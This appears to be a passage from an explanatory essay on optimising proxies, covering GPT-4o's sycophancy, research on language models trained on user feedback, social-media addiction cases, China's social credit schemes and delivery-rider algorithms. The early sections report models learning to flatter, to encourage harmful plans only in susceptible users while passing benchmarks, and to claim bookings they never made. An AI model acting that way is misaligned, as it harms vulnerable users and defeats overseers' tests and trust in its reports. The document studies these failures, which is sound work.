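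OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

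A small calculation shows how modest changes could add up to a sudden one. Say that a frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and quality has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer earns more reward when

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.6w$$

which is true for any $w$ above 0.4. Raising the weight from 0.10 to 0.35 makes no difference to which answer training prefers. Raising it from 0.35 to 0.45 reverses the preference. These numbers are invented, and real training involves many more signals, but the same tipping point can occur with any number of them.

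GPT-4o's sycophancy was mainly a causal failure. Helpful answers tend to please people, but flattery does too, so a model can earn more approval without being more helpful. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an *A/B test*, a live comparison like the headline test, on a small group of users, who seemed to like the update. But that test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it had the same flaw as the training signal it was supposed to check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company overruled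 them because the evaluation and A/B results were good.

The speed of the correction gives some support to critics of the third view. OpenAI noticed an absurd result and stopped, as Dantzig did with the vinegar. But this failure was unusually visible because it affected everyone at once and people could compare the new version with the previous one.

Less visible harm may have gone on for longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Journalists collected these individual cases, which don't show how often such crises happen or how many would have happened without ChatGPT.

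OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) added that the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, but did not describe the new training signal. It said that OpenAI cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do, but that it also tracked whether they returned each day, week or month. Return visits are a form of engagement too, and people may return as readily for flattery as for good advice.

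### Flattering only those who respond to it

A model that misbehaves only with the people who reward it could avoid detection, even if nobody intended it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that ordinary training can produce such a model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models rated its replies, and training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The next round used the updated model.

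The team built four settings. In one, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to return to drugs, violence or theft, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system failed in a way the user couldn't see. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked loaded questions about politics.

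Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in every setting. The AI therapist encouraged people's worst plans. The booking assistant claimed to have bought tickets when it hadn't, or tried to talk people out of the trip. The adviser left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and the political chatbot agreed with people however extreme their views were. The false booking claims show the problem most clearly, because they earn approval while the user still has no ticket.

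At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. So the team made only 2% of the therapist's users susceptible and gave the rest better judgement. A user's background might suggest that she was independent or that she relied heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to use these cues to encourage the susceptible users while giving everyone else sound advice. It learned this even when the background did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

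Some invented approval rates show why training would lead there:

| Chatbot's policy | Approval from 98% | Approval from susceptible 2% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank with everybody | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encouraging with everybody | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Encouraging only with the susceptible | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

An A/B test would show a gain of 1.2 percentage points and no sign of harm. On a service with 100 million users, the same policy would encourage two million people to do something harmful. The user tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation relied on changing users over a long session, whereas this policy needs only one reply and a way to recognise which users will like it.

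Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour, with limited success. Adding examples of safe conduct to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. With this filtering, however, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and started steering people away from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

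Models that had learned to manipulate users often scored no worse than before on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the therapist model that targeted 2% of users was indistinguishable from the original on these tests. Adding safe examples improved the scores without removing the harm. A developer who trusted the tests would therefore have thought the remedy had worked.

The team also let the therapist write out its reasoning before replying, and the therapist almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's own well-being. This looks like self-serving rationalisation, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, so the reasoning is weak evidence of intent.

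The users were simulated, and the researchers decided how the susceptible ones would respond. The researchers acknowledge that one setting, in which users who took the harmful step went on to have a good experience, was unrealistic. The results therefore show that a model could learn to find users who reward bad advice even if they were very rare, but not how many real users would do so. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model. Training over conversations of up to ten steps did not produce noticeably more harm than training over one or two, but the researchers attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

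### Competing for customers, votes and likes

Even a company that would prefer an honest chatbot may be competing with others that care less about honesty. El and Zou (2025) simulated this kind of competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. The title refers to an essay in which the god Moloch is a metaphor for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value. Two versions of a language model wrote rival sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and an audience of 20 simulated people, each with a different biography, chose the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the winning ones. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

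The table gives results for the second method. A winning rate of 50% against the untrained model would mean no improvement. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o judged to misrepresent a product or contain disinformation.

| Task and model | Contests won | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
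| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone although the product description did not mention the material. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the source was at least 78. The models had been instructed to stay truthful. Campaign statements also used populist rhetoric more often, and more posts encouraged unsafe behaviour. Nine of the ten combinations of model and harm got worse under this method.

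This resembles the case of the resident who gave up her friends for exercise points. Only the audience's choice counted towards the score, so the training did nothing to preserve truth. In much the same way, Hackenburg's political chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive.

The headline percentages make the effect look larger than it is. El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, but this is Qwen's change from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter, even though its posts became more popular. Some other changes are tiny. If each figure is based on one message per test item, with 1,024 items, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about nine to about 13, which could easily be chance. The agreement across most of the tests is stronger evidence than any single result, except Qwen's large increase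 on social media.

The simulated audience's tastes might also have differed from real people's, so the team showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained version of Llama and one from the untrained version. People preferred the trained version's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its result with the simulated audience. Training on simulated customers can therefore produce pitches that appeal to real ones. The comparison did not test whether people preferred pitches with false claims, and the great majority of pitches had none.

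### What courts have found about addictive design

Courts have begun to consider whether services that maximise use harm their users. The lawsuits concern features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keep supplying new items until the user decides to stop. If the claims are right, the harm again comes from what the objective leaves out, since time spent on an app does not measure sleep, schoolwork or mental health.

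Young users' cases in Los Angeles have produced one verdict so far. On 25 March 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman known as K.G.M. $6 million, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) says the jury determined that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), so a higher court could still reverse the finding.

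The verdict decides who was legally responsible for harm to one person. It doesn't show how the same features affect the average teenager, or that a different measure of success would have prevented the harm.

Most of the other claims remain allegations. Two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., said they had started using YouTube as early as age three and autoplay and infinite scroll had made their use compulsive. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with both in early November, and that the first school district chosen for trial had settled with all the companies. Thousands of other lawsuits are pending.

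The largest sums are also easy to misread. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every American state and territory about harm to teenagers, and agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for them. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the settlement at $17.1 billion, while other reports say up to $18 billion. The figures may differ partly because of what they include, since $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. The settlement is not a court's finding that the claims were true. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty after a jury had found against it, but that case was about misleading Facebook users on data privacy and hate speech, and Meta said it would appeal (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*,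 2026).

Settlements also limit what outsiders can learn about the link between a company's targets and its users' health. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents from the public. Facebook's angry-face experiment became public only because an employee disclosed it.

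## What scoring people for compliance has done

Companies seldom tell people how a feed scores them, but a government that wants people to follow rules may publish which acts earn and lose points. China's social credit system is the best-known attempt at this, and much of what people outside China believe about it is wrong.

### What China does and does not score

China has no single national score for individuals. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says an all-encompassing score was never part of the plan. "Social credit" is a loose name for thousands of national and local documents, aimed mainly at companies. The system centres on records of who has broken laws or ignored court orders, and on blacklists that carry penalties. In 28 model cities, blacklisted people and companies came to about 0.5% of the population. Between 70%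 and 90% of the entries were for people who could pay what a court said they owed but had not.

Chinese commentators also confuse public records, bank credit files, court blacklists and the ratings that internet platforms give their users. Caixin's *“信用中国”包治所有信用问题？* (2026) ("Can 'Credit China' cure every credit problem?") criticises a professor's video for mixing them up. Beijing Review, a state magazine, answered "yes" when American internet users asked whether China tracks citizens and gives them a social credit score, but it then described a register of who complies with the law.

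China's schemes that give individuals points are local. *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* (Chen and Grossklags, 2025) counts 56, launched between 2017 and 2022. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* counts only 19, perhaps because it looks for schemes that combine rewards with punishments. Most of the 56 emphasise rewards, such as cheaper parking or borrowing library books without a deposit. MERICS compares such schemes to airline loyalty programmes. It found that about 5% of people in Xiamen had activated an account, 1.5% in Wuhu and 15% in Hangzhou, though Hangzhou has since passed five million registered users.

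Few of these schemes seem to involve machine learning. Chen and Grossklags examined four closely. Yiwu and Changde add and deduct fixed numbers of points. Changde, for example, adds 20 for a gift to charity and deducts 30 for breaking a smoking ban. Hangzhou probably uses a more complex model but keeps it secret, and Hainan province discloses very little. A fixed list of points doesn't learn from how people respond, so most of these schemes are evidence about what happens when people pursue a proxy, not about whether AI can control a population.

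China's central government has also restrained local scoring schemes. The central bank halted one in Jiaxing in 2015 for treating citizens unfairly, according to Caixin Global's *Social Credit Scores as an ‘Everything Bucket’*. MERICS reported that by 2021 cities had ended the pilots that used points to steer behaviour beyond what the law requires, or had made them voluntary. The central guideline of March 2025, which Backer (2025) reproduces in *中共中央办公厅国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见*, lets local authorities evaluate individuals to help decide on rewards, but forbids them to use private information or anything unrelated to credit.

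Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) noted that China still had no comprehensive score after that guideline. China had also not enacted a national social credit law by January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, although the government had published a draft in November 2022. The main changes of 2026 concern how offenders can clear their records and how officials rate companies. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) describes unified rules for those ratings, partly meant to help small firms borrow.

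### Names on the front page

One of the earliest points schemes began in 2010 in Suining, a poor county in eastern China. *Trust is good, control is better* (Knight, 2025) describes how local leaders blamed slow growth partly on the character of the residents, whom an official book called "fond of arguing, combative and highly litigious". The county gave everyone 1,000 points and listed 29 acts that would raise or lower the total by 10 to 100 points. Residents lost 35 points for breaking the one-child policy, 50 for a traffic offence and 100 for spreading false information.

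Everybody started with an A, which required more than 970 points, and one 35-point offence was enough to lose it. The grades were meant to affect licences, government contracts and welfare. Within three months, the county had published 1,064 good acts and 1,926 bad ones, with names and addresses, on the front page of the local newspaper.

Officials had collected 5,000 questionnaires before the launch and revised the plan 19 times, yet few residents seemed to have heard of it. The officials were proud enough of the scheme to invite reporters from the *Southern Metropolis Daily*, whose scathing article set off criticism across the country. Some critics compared the grades to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese forces issued during their occupation of China. The county then removed some of the penalties but would not tell journalists which ones. Knight points out that it did not close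 the scheme, contrary to common belief.

### Meritown's 389 rules

The most detailed study of a later scheme is by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas (2024). It covers a city of about a million people in north-east China, which they call "Meritown" to keep it anonymous. Officials elsewhere treat the city as a national model. Liu and Rona-Tas analysed its 2019 rulebook and 45 other policy documents. Between 2019 and 2022 they also observed three communities and carried out more than 100 interviews with residents and officials.

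As Stanford SCCEI's summary explains, every adult in Meritown starts with 1,000 points, which puts them in the third-highest of eight levels. The levels run from AAA to D. People at the top get benefits such as a discount on heating, while the police monitor people at the bottom. The city takes data from banks and the traffic police, and neighbourhood committees report everyday conduct such as how people dispose of rubbish. Residents can appeal online. Of the 389 rules, 124 reward people and 265 punish them. Some examples:

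| Conduct | Points |
|---|---|
| Helping with Covid control | +100 |
| 300 hours of volunteering | +50 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |
| A state teacher working as a private tutor | −20 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |

A single total lets people offset one kind of act with another. A man who abuses his wife can recover his points by volunteering for 300 hours, which does nothing for her. Bankruptcy loses a person as many points as abuse, although it may be nobody's fault. The deduction is the same whatever the person's intent or circumstances, which a court would consider.

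About two-thirds of the punishable acts in Meritown were already illegal or against regulations. The rest are legal, but local officials can penalise people for them. The 71 most serious offences lower a person's level at once, whatever her total. About a quarter of these are political, and two-thirds of the political ones, or around 12 of the 71, involve petitioning the local government, which is legal but embarrasses officials. If these penalties work, fewer people will complain, and the city will look better governed even if nobody has solved their problems. Christiano's imagined police force reached the same result by intimidating people who complained.

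Opportunities to earn points are uneven. Rules specifically for rural residents account for 28% of the penalties and 6% of the chances to earn rewards, while those for urban residents account for 12% and 48%. Government employees have more ways to reach AAA, but the city also watches them more closely and can take points from them for playing cards at work. They must earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and since 2020 only volunteering has counted. Before that rule, a long record of volunteering might have been a sign of public spirit, but now it is also a sign of wanting to be promoted.

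Meritown scores every adult and punishes low scorers, so it doesn't fit MERICS's description of city scores as fully voluntary. But a rulebook and interviews can't show whether people there behave better than they would have without the points.

### Cities have scores too

The officials who score residents work for cities that are themselves scored. Chen and Grossklags describe an index, run by a body under China's main planning agency, that scores 297 cities out of 100 and ranks them every month. The largest item, worth up to 28 points, is the collection, accuracy and security of credit data. Another 53 points depend on how cities apply the system, chiefly to companies. The indicators barely cover whether a city has built a points scheme for its residents. The index publishes only the top 20 of the 36 largest or most senior cities and the top 50 of the other 261, so low-ranked cities are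 not shamed.

Collecting a lot of data is easier than collecting useful data. *China's social credit system is actually quite boring* (Brussee, 2021) reports that the 28 model cities claimed to hold 10 billion pieces of data by mid-2020, more than 70 per resident. Even in these cities, MERICS found at most one or two pieces of genuine credit data per resident, and it says cities inflate their data on a huge scale. Anqing boasted that almost 400 departments contributed data, but one department supplied 90% of the uploads. Cities that gathered more data appeared to blacklist fewer people.

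Brussee thinks officials inflate the numbers because impressive figures help them win promotion. The city index can't fully explain the inflation, which was already widespread by 2022, the date of the version that Chen and Grossklags studied. That version deducts points heavily for falsified material, but a city can still inflate its numbers by uploading millions of accurate but useless records.

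### Harmless and harmful gaming

Chinese officials had been gaming targets long before social credit. *Pernicious Manipulation of Performance Measures in China's Cadre Evaluation System* (Gao, 2015) distinguishes benign gaming from the pernicious kind, in which officials sacrifice the public interest to meet a target. Suppose a township has to plant 10,000 trees by December. If it counts 2,000 that farmers had already planted, its report is misleading but nobody is worse off. If it digs up a productive orchard to make room for saplings, it harms the people the target was meant to help.

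Gao blames pernicious gaming on targets for results combined with large rewards or penalties for meeting or missing them. Officials then misrepresent their performance even when they know this harms the public. If Gao is right, a city can reduce harmful gaming by lowering the stakes, even if its measures stay crude. Lower stakes may be one reason why schemes that offer library books without a deposit have caused less trouble than Suining's, though their small number of users is another.

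The timing of exaggeration also suggests that ambition causes it. *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation* finds that leaders of Chinese cities increasingly exaggerated economic performance over their first term, most of all in its last year. Rivals drove each other to exaggerate more, and those who exaggerated were more likely to win promotion. But exaggerating also put them at a disadvantage, because better results lead to higher targets later (the *ratchet effect*).

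Officials can also please an evaluator without reporting anything false. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* describes a large randomised experiment in which Chinese local civil servants tried to influence the particular person who would evaluate them, partly by moving effort to the tasks that mattered most to that person. Like the resident who gave up seeing friends for exercise points, they did real work, but not necessarily the work that was most needed.

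### When a score improves people and when it makes them cheat

Computer scientists call a general version of this problem *strategic classification*, which is a special case of performative prediction. Someone announces a rule for sorting people, and people change whatever the rule measures to get a better result. Moritz Hardt and colleagues, in *Strategic Classification* (2016), treated all such changes as faking. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan asked in 2019 when a rule can lead people to make real improvements instead.

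Imagine a city that wants residents to visit housebound neighbours and offers 300 yuan off the heating bill to anyone who earns 30 points in a winter. Each visit costs a resident 8 yuan in time and trouble. It produces one line in her logbook and one confirmation from the neighbour. She can also write a false line, which costs her 3 yuan in trouble and worry, or obtain a false confirmation for 10 yuan. The city gives each logbook line a weight of $w$ points and each confirmation $1-w$, so a real visit always earns one point. Earning a point with false lines costs her $3/w$ yuan, so visiting is cheaper when

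$$\frac{3}{w} > 8, \quad \text{or} \quad w < 0.375$$

| Weight on logbook | 30 points by visiting | By false logbook lines | By false confirmations | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 yuan | 90 yuan | Impossible | Fakes the logbook |
| 0.5 | 240 yuan | 180 yuan | 600 yuan | Fakes the logbook |
| 0.25 | 240 yuan | 360 yuan | 400 yuan | Visits |

The reward must also be large enough. If the city cut the discount to 200 yuan and kept the weight at 0.25, she would do nothing, because even the cheapest way to qualify would cost 240 yuan. If only the logbook counted, she would still fake it, and a bigger discount would just make faking more profitable.

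No choice of weights can help if faking everything is cheap enough. If a false confirmation cost only 2 yuan, she could fake both records for 5 yuan, less than the cost of a visit. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if any reasonable rule can get people to put in the right kind of effort, a weighted sum can too. So in their model, a city that can't prevent faking by changing the weights can't prevent it with a more sophisticated formula either. It has to make faking more expensive or measure something else.

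A city can also respond to faking by requiring more visits, but this penalises honest people. Suppose the city counts only logbook lines and wants to reward residents who have already made 30 visits. At 3 yuan a line, a 300-yuan discount will pay for up to 100 false lines, so the city would have to require about 130. A resident with 30 real visits would then have to spend the whole discount on false lines, but an honest resident with 100 real visits would get no discount.

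Real schemes have similar weaknesses. According to Chen and Grossklags, Yiwu gives no points for donations under 3,000 yuan (about $415), two points for donations between 3,000 and 10,000 yuan, and three for anything larger. Someone who wants points will probably give exactly 3,000, because the third point costs another 7,000. The donation is genuine, but the points depend on wealth as well as generosity, and a poor resident who gives 2,900 yuan gets none.

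Publishing the rules helps people improve, but it also helps them cheat. Chen and Grossklags suggest that some cities may keep their methods vague so that people who don't know what counts will be careful about everything. But residents then can't easily challenge an unfair score. In a survey that MERICS cites, 83.9% of respondents feared being put on a blacklist without knowing it.

### Paying debts and buying a clean record

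The court blacklists are the best argument for social credit. Brussee reports that China's Supreme People's Court credits the system with helping to recover 17.08 billion yuan from people and companies that had ignored court orders. The measure is also unusually close to the purpose, because a debtor gets off the list by paying, which is what the court wants. If he falsely claims to have paid, his creditor has a strong reason to object.

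The total recovered is less impressive when divided among the debtors, at about 2,300 yuan (around $355) each. Brussee puts the number of people and companies on blacklists at about 10 million, roughly three-quarters of them for ignoring court orders. The total is also the court's own figure, and some debtors would have paid anyway. Recovering money doesn't make the penalty proportionate either. MERICS found a debtor who owed about 600 yuan on the same blacklist as companies that had defaulted on billions.

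Officials also point to lending. Banks had issued 37.3 trillion yuan in loans through a national credit platform by February 2025, according to Xinhua's *China enhances social credit system to boost high-quality development* (2025). Banks lose money on bad loans, so their use of the platform is some evidence that its records are useful. But the figure includes every loan made through the platform, and banks would have made many of them without it. The same report cites 80.7 billion records on 180 million businesses, about 450 each, but given the model cities' claims, that number alone is not evidence that the records are good.

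The government's other evidence of success is that records are improving. In China Daily's *Market entities' credit performance up* (2026), the tax authority says the number of creditworthy businesses is rising and more companies are repairing their records. New rules on credit repair took effect on 1 April 2026, according to CMS, a law firm. Repair can mean that a company has paid its taxes, but Caixin warns of a grey market in agents who promise to clean people's records for a fee, and a count of repairs doesn't distinguish the two. Economic Daily's *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026) ("There is no easy way to repair credit") stresses that repair changes an entry from "unrepaired" to "repaired" but does not delete it, so a lender can still see that something went wrong.

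The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018 and found that 80% approved of social credit systems and only 1% disapproved. Her questions covered commercial schemes such as Alibaba's Sesame Credit, which far more people had used than any city's scheme. People in an autocracy may also hesitate to criticise the government in a survey. In a later experiment by Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao, students who learned that the government could use social credit for repression supported it less. Many people probably approved sincerely, but some of the approval depended on their not having been told about this use.

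### Delivery riders and a clock that learns

China's meal-delivery platforms have gone further than its cities in using systems that learn from the people they control. In September 2020, the magazine *Renwu*'s investigation "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System" described how the two largest platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, used software to set a time limit for each order. The longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders lost pay for late deliveries, so many of them ran red lights and rode against traffic.

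The software learned from records of past deliveries, which included how long a rider took but not the red lights he ran to do it. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the magazine that as riders got faster, the algorithm learned from their faster deliveries and shortened the time limits again.

An invented example shows how a time limit can keep tightening. A delivery takes 42 minutes if the rider obeys traffic laws and at least 30 if the rider breaks them all. Riders aim to arrive three minutes before the limit to avoid a fine. Each month, the platform resets the limit to last month's average delivery time plus one minute.

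| Month | Time limit | Average delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 2 | 43 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 3 | 41 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 7 | 33 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 8 and after | 31 minutes | 30 minutes |

From the third month, a rider who obeys the law is always late. By the eighth month, the time limits have stopped changing and the platform's forecasts are accurate, because nearly everybody is riding as dangerously as possible. This can happen without anyone at the platform wanting riders to break the law. The riders could loosen the limits if they all slowed down, but any rider who slows down alone loses money. This is the ratchet effect again, except that software raises the target automatically and each rider who speeds makes the target harder for everyone else to meet.

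*Renwu* cited police figures from several cities. In Shanghai, a delivery rider was killed or injured every two and a half days on average in the first half of 2017. In Chengdu, police recorded nearly 10,000 traffic violations by riders over seven months of 2018, and 196 accidents in which 155 people were killed or injured. These figures show that the work was dangerous, but they don't measure how much of the danger came from the time limits. The number of riders was also growing quickly, and riders paid per order have a reason to hurry whatever the limit is.

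Both platforms responded within about a day. Ele.me said it would add a button letting customers give a rider five or ten extra minutes, and many people accused it of passing its responsibility to customers. Meituan said its system would allow riders eight minutes of flexibility, for example to wait for a lift or slow down at a junction. A fixed allowance helps at first, but if the system keeps learning from riders who speed, later limits can shrink until the extra time is gone. In the invented example, adding eight minutes to one month's limit would delay the decline without stopping it.

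In July 2021, seven government agencies told platforms not to judge riders by "the strictest algorithm" but to choose moderate targets. Meituan then explained that it calculated four estimates for each delivery and gave riders the longest, so the limit no longer depended on a single learned forecast. It later promised to phase out fines for late deliveries by the end of 2025 and began replacing them with a points scheme. Without fines, riders have less reason to speed, but a rider who finishes sooner can still take another order, and his delivery time still goes into the data.

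## Whether better objectives, limits or bans correct the distortion

Meituan changed the measure behind its riders' time limits and then made the consequences of missing them less severe. Some remedies for feeds and chatbots also change the measure, while others reduce the consequences attached to it. Some have been tested in much more realistic conditions than others.

| What the remedy changes | Examples | Tested on |
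|---|---|---|
| The measure | Surveys, quality scores, approval across political divides | Real users |
| Which effects earn reward | Penalties for changing preferences, myopic training, a second system that discourages long sessions | Mostly simulated users |
| How hard the system optimises | Early stopping, staying close to a baseline | Toy problems and simulations |
| Who sets the goal | Settings for each user | Real users |
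| What is legal | European bans and duties | A few early cases |

### Asking people what they want to see

A platform can ask users whether a post was worth their time. It can't ask about every post, so it surveys a random sample of users, trains a model to predict their answers, and adds the prediction to the ranking formula as another weighted term. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which already used such surveys. One platform's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Even so, when Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

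Platforms also score the quality of posts, for example by training a model to recognise clickbait. The benefits can take months to appear. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. When Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. Companies often decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, when YouTube's change would have appeared to reduce use and Facebook's to increase it.

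Surveys also have weaknesses. Asking whether something was "worth your time" sets a low standard, and platforms struggle to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. A company can also pick a question to suit a decision it has already made. Former employees say Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

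Cunningham and colleagues think better surveys and quality scores are the most promising near-term remedies. Four of the ten authors worked for LinkedIn or Pinterest, and much of their evidence comes from private experiments. They report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months.

### Approval from both sides

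Another measure favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, which researchers call *bridging*. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans approve of one post, while 30% and 25% approve of another. The first post ranks higher by average approval, at 32% to 27.5%, but the second ranks higher if each post is scored by whichever party approves of it less, at 25% to 4%. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality, but this finding doesn't show what happens when a feed optimises for diverse approval.

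*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings on real feeds. A browser extension changed what American users saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. The study included 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept their ordinary feeds. The table shows the effect on an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties.

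| What the ranking did | Change in hostility (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Moved constructive posts up | Not significant |
| Moved constructive posts up and insults and outrage down | −0.042 |
| Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |
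| All five combined | −0.027 |

The combined effect was to narrow the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because they became cooler towards their own. People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X is some evidence that its own ranking was not the best even at keeping people on the site.

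The ranking closest to the bridging idea did not significantly reduce hostility by itself, and it reduced the time people spent on X. But it used a language model's estimate of what average Republicans and Democrats would value, so the result doesn't rule out that a ranking based on their actual approval would work. The news ranking was meant to teach people about current affairs, but it reduced hostility without detectably increasing their knowledge.

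Users also reported slightly worse experiences (−0.038 standard deviations overall), mainly with the news ranking and the ranking that challenged stereotypes. The researchers found no effect on well-being or support for political violence. They tested ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect, ten tests at the 5% level they used for hostility would produce an average of one false positive in every two studies. Piccardi's experiment found a similar result, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the hostility finding.

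Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because authors would write more constructively to reach readers. Authors might also learn to put the same attacks in compassionate language. The experiment changed too few feeds to affect what authors wrote, so it could not test either possibility.

### Penalising changes in what people want

Even with a better measure, a system can raise its score by changing its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans argued that existing remedies for user tampering fall short. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating such changes before releasing a recommender and penalising the suspicious ones. Their method has five steps:

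1. Collect records of the items people saw and the ones they chose.
2. Train a network to infer people's changing preferences from those records. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method assumes a formula for how they lead to choices and adjusts the network until its guesses predict the next choice well.
3. Simulate the new recommender. It offers a list, the model of the user picks an item, and that choice joins the history for the next round.
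4. Simulate the same users with items chosen at random, as a rough estimate of how their preferences would have moved without the recommender.
5. Train the new recommender to offer items that people would value under their current preferences, their initial preferences and their preferences in the random simulation.

If $u_t$ is a list of numbers describing a user's preferences at time $t$ and $x_t$ describes the item she chose, the recommender's reward is

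$$u_t \cdot x_t + \nu_1\, u_0 \cdot x_t + \nu_2\, u_t^{\text{random}} \cdot x_t$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalty. The initial and random-feed preferences define a range that the designers trust, and a recommender that pushes people far outside it loses reward.

Suppose a feed has drawn a man into watching videos of neighbours quarrelling. He now values such a video at 8, but would have valued it at −2 when he joined and at −1 if his feed had been random. Weighted equally, these values add up to 5. A gardening video that he would value at 4 in all three cases totals 12, so the penalised recommender shows him the gardening video.

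The table gives results for simulated users. "Engagement" means the value of the chosen items under current preferences. Small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
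| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

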